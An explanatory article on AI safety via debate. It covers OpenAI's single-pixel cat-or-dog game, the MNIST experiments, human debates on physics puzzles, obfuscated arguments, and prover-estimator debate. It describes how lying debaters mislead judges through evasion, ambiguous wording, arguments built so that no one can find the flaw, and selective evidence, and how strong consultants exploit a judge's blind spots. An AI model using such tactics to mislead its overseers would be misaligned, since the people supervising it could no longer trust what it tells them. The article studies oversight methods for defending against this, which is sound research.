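# OpenAI's single-pixel debate game and the human debate experiments that followed

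## How was the game played, and why might one pixel be enough?

The single-pixel debate game is a three-player web game that OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, released in May 2018. Two debaters look at a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog. The honest debater argues for the true answer and the liar for the false one. The judge, who cannot see the photograph, decides which debater is telling the truth. Each debater may show the judge a single pixel of the photograph. People play all three roles, but OpenAI meant the game as a small model of a person supervising AI systems that know more than the person does.

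A standard way to train an AI system to behave as people want is to have them judge its behaviour and reward what they approve of. This stops working when the behaviour is too complicated for them to judge. *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI post that announced the game, gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A human observer may have no idea whether a given action by either agent is good. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot check unaided.

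In the full version of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the debaters are AI systems. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Neither debater has to lie in this version, and the two may even give the same answer. The researchers hope that training rewards honesty, based on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

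"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't consider every destination. The debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and if both debaters choose their best available reply at each turn, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice watching two Go professionals can't evaluate their moves but can count the score at the end.

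This idea has a mathematical version in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who hears from only one agent can settle roughly the problems in the class NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are quick to check. Irving and colleagues show that two opposed agents who take turns arguing can lead the same judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. This class contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in board games of limited length. The proof assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers offer it only as an analogy.

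The idea was hard to test on people in 2018 because hardly any AI systems could out-think humans and none could argue well in ordinary language. So the researchers gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning. The debaters could see something the judge could not, and only a limited amount of it could be revealed. A photograph suits this hidden-information design because it holds far more than a short conversation can convey.

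The substitute is imperfect. A judge who can't see the photograph still understands every sentence about ears and noses, but a judge of a dispute in advanced mathematics may not know what most of the words mean. Whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog also has a right answer that doesn't depend on anybody's values. In MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?*, Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said of the wider proposal that agents might already need a solid grasp of human values to debate a question of values intelligibly, even though the training is supposed to give them that grasp.

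### The rules and the website

The players first choose a theme, such as cats and dogs, and upload a picture that the judge can't see. They then flip a coin to decide who tells the truth and who lies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Debate Game teaches you and your friends how to lie* (2018). The coin flip is there because both players might otherwise choose to be honest, and then the game would test nothing.

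After that, the debaters talk to the judge, either in the same room or over any text channel. Anything they say may be false. They can also draw rectangles on the photograph, but the judge sees these on a blank background, so a rectangle shows where something is supposed to be but not what is there. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per game, and the website guarantees that its colour is real.

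Without that guarantee, the judge would have only two people's claims to rely on. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody uncovers the coin.

Robert Lord built the site. Its code is public under the MIT licence, and the README of *Single pixel debate game* lists its status as "Archive", with no further updates expected. Anyone may run a copy, but they need their own account with Firebase, the hosting and database service the original used, and either a key for the photo site Flickr or another source of pictures.

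### The green eye and the blade of grass

The paper and the post both describe a typical game. Alice is honest and says the picture shows a cat, while Bob has to say it shows a dog. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and tells the judge that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that there is an eye there, and he can't safely deny the green, because Alice could reveal it. So he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green thing is a blade of it. Alice answers that a blade of grass would extend to the top or bottom of the rectangle, so there should be green there too. Bob must then make a claim about those pixels as well. The exchange continues until Bob has run out of plausible explanations and the two disagree about a single pixel, at which point Alice reveals that pixel and wins.

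The honest player usually won OpenAI's informal games. Although a photograph has millions of pixels, Irving and colleagues call the one-pixel limit "not serious" because Alice can state the colour of any pixel in words without revealing it. If she states it falsely, Bob, who can see the photograph, uses his one reveal on that pixel and she loses. If Bob doesn't challenge the claim, he has in effect conceded it, and the judge can take the colour as known. The judge can therefore learn the colours of many pixels without the debaters revealing any of them. How many depends on the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

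The argument holds only if the judge treats one proven falsehood as decisive, because a debater who has revealed a pixel to expose a small lie cannot reveal another to expose a bigger one.

A pixel shows only a colour, but a disagreement about a whole picture can still come down to one pixel. In an invented example, the debaters disagree about how many pixels are green in a patch of 64. The true number is 20 and the liar says 28. The judge asks the liar to split the patch in two and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to 28, so at least one of them is false, and the honest debater points to a false one. The liar must then split that half, and this continues until they disagree about a single pixel.

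| Pixels still in dispute | Liar's count of green | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28 | 20 |
| 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

After six halvings, the liar is falsely claiming that one pixel is green. The honest debater reveals that pixel. The judge has done six small additions and looked at one pixel. The same procedure takes 24 halvings for a 12-megapixel photograph.

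Irving and colleagues use this procedure for counting prime numbers, where the judge ends by testing whether a single number is prime. They also point out that a debate about any statistic, even a plain average, has a length that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. The debaters must be able to calculate the statistic for every subset, and the judge must be able to understand which subset they mean, which is easier when the subset is half of a rectangle than when it is half of "the evidence that this drug is safe".

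Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved a stronger version. One debater writes out an entire calculation, including every intermediate result, and the other names one wrong step. The judge reads the name of the step, looks up its claimed result and the two values that went into it, and checks only that step. In the green-pixel example, the liar would write down 127 numbers, 64 for the pixels and 63 for the subtotals, and the honest debater would point to one. For a calculation of *s* elementary logical steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. As in the 2018 proof, the debaters are all-powerful. The judge also has to know in advance which values feed into which step.

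The cat-or-dog game differs from counting on that last requirement, because everyone agrees on how subtotals make a total, but there is no agreed rule for telling from an image's colours whether it shows a dog.

### Where players got stuck

The gap appeared as soon as people played. One early player won many games and became more hopeful about debate, but found that a single pixel could reliably settle only one feature, the shape of the pupil. If the debater arguing for a cat draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and the one arguing for a dog draws a square box, some pixels must lie inside one box but outside the other. The debaters have to disagree about those pixels, so revealing one of them settles the dispute.

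Whiskers worked far less well, although they are good evidence for a cat. A whisker is a thin line of light pixels against darker ones, and any one light pixel could equally be white fur or light glinting off black fur. To convey the line, a debater would have to draw many tiny rectangles or read out a long list of pixels, and the judge would have to assemble the picture mentally.

Shades of colour also caused problems. In one game a debater revealed a pixel that was supposedly part of the pupil, and it was dark grey (#404040 in web colour code). The opponent then revealed the pixel right next to it, which was nearly black (#080808), and said that this was the real pupil. Neither debater had lied about a colour. The player also worried about liars who shade every claim slightly, such as by calling light grey "medium grey", because no single reveal would clearly expose the lie. An honest debater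 might hesitate to use the only reveal on it in case worse lies followed. At the extreme, a liar could describe a version of the photograph altered very slightly everywhere, just enough to turn it into the other animal.

A reader of this account had a good answer to the complaint about shades, which was to make the debaters state exact values. A pixel's colour is three numbers between 0 and 255, so #404040 is 64, 64, 64. A debater who has to give the numbers can't get by with "medium grey", and the judge can rule against anyone who insists on vague descriptions. If both debaters have to list the values for the entire photograph, the honest one can't be beaten on colours, because the two lists will differ somewhere and revealing one pixel there shows which list is false.

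The player agreed but thought this was irrelevant. Dictating a 12-megapixel photograph means reading out 36 million numbers, and debate is supposed to save the judge's time. A judge who lacks the debaters' expertise also couldn't do much with the raw data. Exact values can't settle a disagreement in which both sides accept every value. Here, for example, the two pixels really did have values of 64 and 8, and the debaters disagreed about which one belonged to the pupil.

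Disputes about meaning can depend on facts that aren't in the photograph. The same player once argued, honestly, that an animal had to be a cat because it had a tortoiseshell coat, a colouring that dogs can't have. A pixel can show that a patch of fur is orange, but not that dogs can't be tortoiseshell. A judge who didn't know that rule had only the speaker's confident manner to go on, and a liar could have made up a similar rule just as confidently. In another game the player was judging, and the two debaters agreed that the animal had a colouring that occurs only in dogs. The debater arguing for a cat apparently didn't know that, but the judge did, and this knowledge settled the dispute.

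The oddest case, which the player heard about from colleagues, involved a drawing that could pass for a cat or a dog. One debater thought it was a cat and the other thought it was a dog, but through a mix-up both believed they were the liar, so each argued against what they saw. They disagreed about which animal the large round pupils and pink triangular nose indicated, not about any single pixel. Real questions, such as whether a drug is safe, are more like this drawing than like a clear photograph.

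Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that many judgments weigh several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. Their remedy is for one debater to summarize all the evidence and for the other to attack any part of the summary. They think this works when the considerations simply add up, as green pixels do, but they don't know whether it works in other cases. I think whiskers, noses and coat patterns are one of those other cases, because they don't simply add up.

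### What reveals can do without talk

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) instead model debate mathematically, without free-form argument. A debater can only state the value of one feature of the world at a time, such as one pixel, and the judge can verify one feature per debate. They start from the one-pixel argument that lying is never worthwhile if an opponent can point to the lie and the judge can check and punish it. They therefore assume that every statement is true and study what a debater can still achieve by choosing which truths to tell.

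If each debater may state *N* features, the debate is sure to reach the right answer when the question depends on *N* features or fewer, because the honest debater can state all of them without help. If the question depends on even one more feature, the answer can be as wrong as possible in the worst case. With one pixel each and no conversation, the guarantee therefore covers only questions that a single pixel decides.

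Kovařík and Carey's examples of failure carry over easily to the patch of 64 pixels. If the question is whether all the pixels are green, and they are, the honest debater has to reveal all 64, while the liar only has to avoid helping. If the question is whether the number of green pixels is odd, the judge stays at fifty-fifty until the last pixel is revealed, because that pixel can always flip the answer. A liar can also stall by revealing something true that looks damaging and takes several more reveals to explain away. As an easy check for such problems, they suggest changing who speaks last. If the result changes much, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

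Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when a debater reports accurately and the judge reaches the correct verdict, the debater can still choose which truths the judge sees, and so convey things that have nothing to do with the question.

Both 64-pixel puzzles become easy if the debaters can talk again. A liar who says that some pixel isn't green can be told to name it, and the honest debater then reveals that pixel. The odd-or-even question can be settled with the same six halvings as the count. Kovařík and Carey thought that broad claims which commit a debater to something checkable were probably critical to making debate work, and they illustrated this with their own cat-or-dog game. One debater says that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. Eventually one says that a certain pixel is white, the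 other says it is brown, and the judge checks it. This settles the argument because both debaters accept that a brown dog's ear has no white pixels. If a liar replies that this dog's ear has a white tip, checking the pixel no longer settles the argument.

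## What did the 2018 trials show?

The human trials were informal games among colleagues, which the honest debater usually won. Irving and colleagues say that lying is extremely difficult once the players know how to play. They don't report the number of games or the win rate, and they leave formal tests to future work.

Irving returned to the game in February 2019 in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, written with Amanda Askell. They ask psychologists and other social scientists to help design debate experiments with people in every role, and they give a sample exchange about a photograph of a puppy with long, floppy ears. The honest debater draws a box around one ear. The liar draws a box around part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest debater answers that part of the head would then have to be in a spot where there is brick. The liar says the ear is sticking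 out from behind the bricks. The honest debater replies that there should then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but the whole area is one colour. The liar resigns before either debater has revealed a pixel.

The liar in this exchange has to invent a wall in front of the animal on the spot, which soon creates a new problem, while the honest debater only has to look at the photograph. This makes the game easier for the honest debater, but partly for a reason that might not apply to AI.

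### Why the honest side's wins are weak evidence

One early player's group noticed that the honest side had an advantage whenever everyone was allowed to speak quickly. An honest player can point out the eyes, nose, ears and paws immediately, while a liar has to check whether each lie could be exposed and whether each true statement would give the animal away. A liar might try to imagine a complete fake photograph before the game starts, but the player found that the planning time wasn't quite long enough.

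A judge can identify the liar without following any argument. Irving and Askell describe a judge who asks each debater to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player does this easily, while the liar stumbles. An AI liar might not have this tell, because it could take as long as it needed over each sentence, or generate a fake image and describe that. If the judge catches the liar by noticing hesitation, the game hasn't tested whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

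OpenAI's players knew about the problem. Irving and colleagues say they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. But they don't state the limit, and the result depends on it. The honest side may win on fluency alone if the judge can ask anything at any speed, while even a clumsy liar may go undetected if the judge can ask very little. The early player suggested instead giving the liar a real photograph of the other animal, as similar as possible to the true one, so that the liar could describe something rather than invent it.

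The 2018 trials were a few rounds among colleagues, so they don't show how well a skilled liar would do. Irving and Askell say that an experiment should find out whether the *winning strategy* is honest, rather than whether honest people happened to win. Debaters picked at random might lose as liars only because they haven't practised. Experimenters can let people practise against each other and keep the ones who win most, but they still can't be sure that no better lie exists.

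Irving and Askell list nine things they want from a debate experiment, though the last two are optional or merely desirable. They judge that single-pixel debate does well on six and badly on three.

| What the experiment needs | Why | Single-pixel debate |
|---|---|---|
| A known true answer | Experimenters must be able to score the result | Yes, the animal is obvious to the debaters |
| Plausible false answers | Otherwise honesty wins for uninteresting reasons | Yes, almost anything fits one or two pixels |
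| Debaters who know more than the judge | Otherwise the judge could simply answer | Yes, only they see the photograph |
| A full proof too long for the debate | Otherwise one debater could prove the answer alone | Yes, it would be a huge list of pixels and how they relate |
| Some facts the judge can check | Otherwise there are only competing claims | Yes, the revealed pixels |
| No tells | A human liar's difficulties may not carry over to AI | No, the judge can easily force them |
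| Enough data | Chance could explain a small result | Yes for questions, since photographs are plentiful |
| A link to known human biases | Debate might correct a bias or amplify it | No |
| A realistic task | The eventual questions are in science, ethics and so on | No |

The failure to control for tells most weakens the informal result, because tells alone could produce it. The usual way to reduce them is to show the judge a finished transcript, which hides tone of voice, eye contact and pauses. Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version of the game without more careful design. The game also lacks realism, so even a perfectly run cat-or-dog experiment would provide little evidence about whether a judge can be talked out of a mistaken moral view, as the 2018 paper acknowledges.

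### Handwritten digits

The only measured experiment in the 2018 paper involved no human participants. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits in white on black. They trained two small neural networks as judges, one to name a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels and the other from four. The six-pixel judge named 59.4% of the digits correctly and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

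The judge then stayed fixed during the debates, because training it would have required the true answers, and debate is supposed to work without them. The debaters were search programs and needed no training. Before each move, a debater tried 10,000 continuations of the game and used the judge's scores to see which ones worked, which is close to perfect play against that particular judge.

In each game the honest debater names the true digit and the liar names a false one. They take turns revealing non-black pixels, four or six in total, and the judge then decides which of the two digits fits better. Neither debater can misreport a pixel, so the liar can only mislead by choosing which ones to show. In OpenAI's example the digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater reveals pixels in the top right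 corner, where most 6s are empty, and the judge picks 5.

The honest debater won 88.9% of the games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The scoring favored the liar, because the researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie worked. The search program sometimes plays badly by chance, so the liar could also win by luck in one of the nine games. To reduce this effect, the researchers averaged three runs per lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater's win rates were slightly lower, at 87.7% and 83.8%.

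The judge's accuracy figures of 59.4% without debate and 88.9% with it come from different tasks, although the paper's summary presents the difference as an improvement due to debate. The judge chose among ten digits in the first task and between two, one of which was always right, in the second. The second task is harder than it sounds because the liar can try every lie, but the honest debater still knows which digit to rule out and can choose pixels to do so.

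The same paper reports a fairer comparison, in which the game is played without precommitment. Precommitment is the rule that a debater must name an answer at the start and stick to it. Without it, the judge chooses among all ten digits, as it does when the pixels are chosen at random, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit.

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
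| Honest wins, no precommitment, honest moves first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
| Honest wins, no precommitment, liar moves first | 68.4% | 81.5% |
| **Average without precommitment** | **59.7%** | **74.4%** |
| Honest wins, precommitment, honest moves first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| Honest wins, precommitment, liar moves first | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| **Average with precommitment** | **85.2%** | **88.9%** |

On this comparison, the gain is 15 percentage points rather than 29.5 with six pixels, and 11.5 points rather than 37 with four. That is still a clear advantage for honesty, since an opponent chose half the pixels to mislead. Irving and colleagues say this is because an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

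Precommitment also makes the order of play matter much less. With four pixels and no precommitment, the honest debater does 17.4 points better when the liar moves first. Precommitment reduces this difference to 2.9 points. The version with precommitment therefore does better on Kovařík and Carey's check, which is to change who speaks last. In the human game, the liar has committed to an animal but not to a particular picture of it, and can still add grass or a brick wall when they need one for their argument.

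The liar found it easiest to pass off other digits as an 8 or a 9, especially a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of letting the debaters show only non-black pixels. The best evidence that a digit isn't an 8 is a black spot where an 8 would have a white line, and the rules don't let the honest debater show it.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the human game was meant to test. The honest side has an advantage on handwritten digits when both sides can show only true evidence and the judge is a program that doesn't account for the debaters having chosen the evidence. Neither side makes false statements about pixels, so the experiment doesn't test whether the other side could refute them.

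### The 2026 rerun

The 2018 paper compared debate only with random pixels. It had no consultancy condition, in which a single adviser makes a case unopposed. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a later human study at New York University was the first to compare debate with consultancy. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong with code under the GitHub name emparu, makes the same comparison in the image experiment.

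The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. They used MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images called FashionMNIST, and CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Each collection also had a "whitened" version, which removes the simplest statistical differences between the classes and leaves only finer structure.

Unlike in 2018, nobody had to argue for an assigned answer. The consultant named whichever class it could make most convincing to the judge and showed the four cells that best supported it. In a debate, the first player also named a class, but an opponent chose two of the four cells and tried to lower the judge's confidence in that class. The main score was how often the first player named the true class. *My personal research agenda version 1*, which describes an earlier, digits-only run of the setup,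 explains that debate is a way to train the first player, and that only this player's answers matter after training.

The experimenters could also adjust how strong the players were. The strongest player always made the best move against the judge. Weaker ones chose at random from a longer list of good moves, and the weakest chose cells entirely at random. Even the weakest player had some skill, because it named the class that the judge would score best on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. The table shows how often each method gave the true class with a fixed judge trained only on random cells.

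| Images | Judge alone, one random set | Best average over all sets | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

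Consultancy got worse on all six sets of images as the consultant got stronger, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. A strong consultant can search for the rare set of four cells that makes the judge confident in a wrong answer. Debate stayed roughly steady because the opponent's cells counteract such misleading selections, and at full strength it beat consultancy on all six sets.

But debate hardly improved on the average over random cells. Even at the best setting for each set of images, with equally strong debaters, it was ahead by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. The experimenters conclude that the opponent mainly stopped the first player from exploiting the judge's blind spots. That is useful, but it differs from the benefit expected from the complexity-theory argument, in which the opponent's replies let a judge settle questions that the judge couldn't settle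 from one-sided evidence.

A judge trained on random cells doesn't account for the fact that a player chose the evidence. The experimenters therefore also trained judges on the games themselves, using the true answers, which Irving and colleagues had avoided. This is unrealistic for questions whose answers nobody knows, but it removes the judge's obvious blind spots. When the trained judge could see which class the first player had named, consultancy scored 94.4% on MNIST and two-turn debates scored between 93.4% and 94.1%. On whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy scored 75.5% and two-turn debates between 75.4% and 76.2%. Four-turn debates did worse than both, and the experimenters have no clear explanation. The judges had mostly learned to accept the first player's claim, and the first player had an incentive to make true claims because the judge could detect some false ones.

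One version of the game failed because it let the opponent name its class straight after the first player. When the first player's answer was strong, the opponent's best move was to copy it. Both then got the same score regardless of the outcome, so neither had an incentive to show the judge one cell over another. On MNIST, the first player in the two-turn version still named the right digit 93.8% of the time, but a judge who saw only the revealed cells was right 58.4% of the time, slightly less often than with random cells. Making the opponent wait until all the cells were visible before naming a class fixed this. The failure matters for the full proposal because both debaters may give the same answer there too.

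The cat-or-dog game relied mostly on conversation, but the rerun had none. As a small step towards it, the experimenters let the players attach a one-bit signal to each cell, with no meaning except what the judge learned to give it. Accuracy hardly changed, and the players mostly used the signals to repeat the answer that the judge could already see. The experimenters suspect that image games are a poor test of the value of arguments. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out every argument from the visible cells, so arguments should help most when a judge has the evidence but can't work through it, whereas the judge in the cat-or-dog game is missing the evidence.

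## Did honest debaters win when people argued harder questions?

A layperson who judges two experts has a harder job than the judge of a cat-or-dog game, because the layperson couldn't settle the question even after seeing all the evidence. OpenAI's researchers tried a few informal debates of this kind about theoretical computer science, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes two of them. Both debaters knew the subject, and one of them lied. The debaters could show the judge a short extract from Wikipedia instead of a pixel, but not from a page that answered the question directly.

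The first debate was about whether P, the class of problems computers can solve quickly without random numbers, is probably equal to BPP, the class they can solve quickly with them. To reduce cues about who was lying, the debaters wrote a transcript with little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to several others. Even the layperson in the room believed the liar, after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but didn't know about it, because the layperson had said so little.

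In the second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can find out whether any setting of a logical circuit's inputs makes its output true. The liar described a fast method. The honest debater asked for the exact operation it used, then quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1 and showed with a short calculation that the operation broke this rule. The liar said a later step would correct the total, and the honest debater answered that the laws of physics also hold before that step. Everyone who judged this debate picked the honest side, including people who only read the transcript. The dispute had narrowed to one checkable point, as in the pixel game, but the two debates are only anecdotes, and their results were opposite.

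### Physics puzzles

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a longer project at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried debates about a text that the judge saw only in short quotations. They preferred physics because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, and they thought debate would eventually have to handle such concepts.

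At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, for judges hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These judges tended to rush. The team then brought in able, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. So the researchers stopped looking for small statistical improvements and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes with the debate.

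The liars had several ways to avoid defeat, and the simplest was to evade questions. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The liar pretended not to understand and asked an unrelated question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered.

A liar could also control the framing by breaking the puzzle down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true. Honest debaters did worse when they only attacked this account than when they presented their own explanation.

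Ambiguity was harder to counter. One liar argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water than before, but the tub needn't overflow, because the air pocket no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, the total displacement doesn't rise. The liar could switch between these meanings depending on which step the honest debater attacked. Explaining the switch took more words than the format allowed and often failed to convince the judge.

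### Recursion and cross-examination

The first fix was recursion, which makes the whole debate depend on one disputed claim. Both debaters support their answers with two to four short claims and then object to parts of each other's case. Each debater then accepts or challenges the other's objections. The next round covers only one of the challenged objections, and this repeats until nothing is in dispute or the debate reaches a set depth. The judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the debate. To be cautious, the researchers let the liar choose which objection to pursue.

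Barnes and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a liar can exploit an ambiguous phrase. The liar says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, the liar has to defend the claim that five of them are at most 10, when only four are. The liar then says that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". This is true if the range includes 5, though the liar has then counted 5 twice, and false if it doesn't, because the only prime left is 7. Recursion has isolated the false claim, but the liar can still choose a meaning after seeing the attack.

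Cross-examination removes that choice. The honest debater questions a copy of the liar from the moment the liar made the claim. This copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. The honest debater attacks the count if the copy says the range excludes 5, and the addition if it says the range includes 5. If copies contradict each other, the honest debater can show this to the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

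Saving a copy of a person isn't easy, as it is with an AI system, so the researchers had human debaters go back to the earlier point and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. This requires good faith. They also proposed teams of two, in which a partner who hasn't seen the later rounds answers the question.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be far too long to write out. The researchers thought cross-examination also helped in practice. But the theoretical result again assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and that assumption led to the next problem.

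### Lies that nobody can locate

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a liar could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The liar claims that the number has no prime factors, and supports this with two claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of the two is false, but reliably picking a false one in every round would require the ability to factor RSA-2048. The honest debater therefore has to guess, and the liar then splits the chosen range in the same way.

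Halving the image exposed the false count of green pixels because the honest debater could see which half's count was wrong. If only one of the final steps is false, a debater who guesses between two branches ten times will reach it in an average of one debate out of 1,024.

The judge can't rule against a debater just because the opponent suspects an error somewhere. The honest debater needs a long proof to show that the test is reliable, and the liar can say that this proof must contain a mistake too. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, because all the steps in the honest proof and almost all the steps in the false argument are correct.

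Barnes and Christiano don't think that RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics puzzles worried them more. They could build obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they had been studying, and saw no easy way to tell those arguments from honest ones. Barnes played both sides of one debate, about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She knew that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she also had an argument for the wrong answer, based on the rule that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, and couldn't find the mistake in it.

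A liar can build such arguments with a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion, the liar picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies the conclusion. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The liar can defend each claim in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

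Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. The researchers wrote out less than half of the honest argument for one physics puzzle, and it already had about 30 steps. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that debate could be trusted only when an argument was short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Experts are justifiably confident about many things without being able to write out such an argument.

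### Betting on where the flaw is

One theoretical reply is to stop requiring the honest side to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. The prover scores when the estimator's next probabilities are inconsistent with the previous ones in the direction the prover named. In the final round, human judgment replaces the estimator's next probabilities.

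Suppose a lying prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten subclaims again, the next estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an error that neither side can find.

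The proof that honesty is the better strategy needs two main assumptions. The honest prover must know the right answer to every subclaim, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Serious flaws in up to a sixth of the studies wouldn't change the majority verdict. The chance that the verdict is wrong is at most four times the chance that a given study is wrong, however many studies there are. But if an argument has ten steps and all of them must hold, the multiple is ten, and the method has essentially no advantage over checking steps at random. Mathematical proofs usually need every step to hold.

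An honest prover who can't find a stable argument may lose. The method can therefore reject true answers, but a liar still gains nothing on average. This guarantee covers average rewards in training, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

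Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but not persuaded that it solved her problem. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the method, she wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always thought the difficulty was accepting good arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and the method rejects many of those. I think she is right, because the honest physics arguments were long chains in which one error could undo the conclusion.

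Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the method in *When Debate Fails*, but the models didn't learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou used models with only about a billion parameters, which is very small for 2026, and trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts rather than to beat the prover. The result is better evidence about the difficulty of training than about the theory.

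### Stories that the judge hasn't read

Researchers at New York University returned to hiding information from the judge, using a long story instead of a photograph. They used QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters could read the whole story, and each argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one.

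Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, began with one argument per side. They hired 14 writers, who supported each argument with up to three extracts from the story. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any extracts or arguments provided. With the story alone, they answered 62.5% to 70.2% of questions correctly, depending on how the experimenters had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the extracts raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 67.7% and 71.7%.

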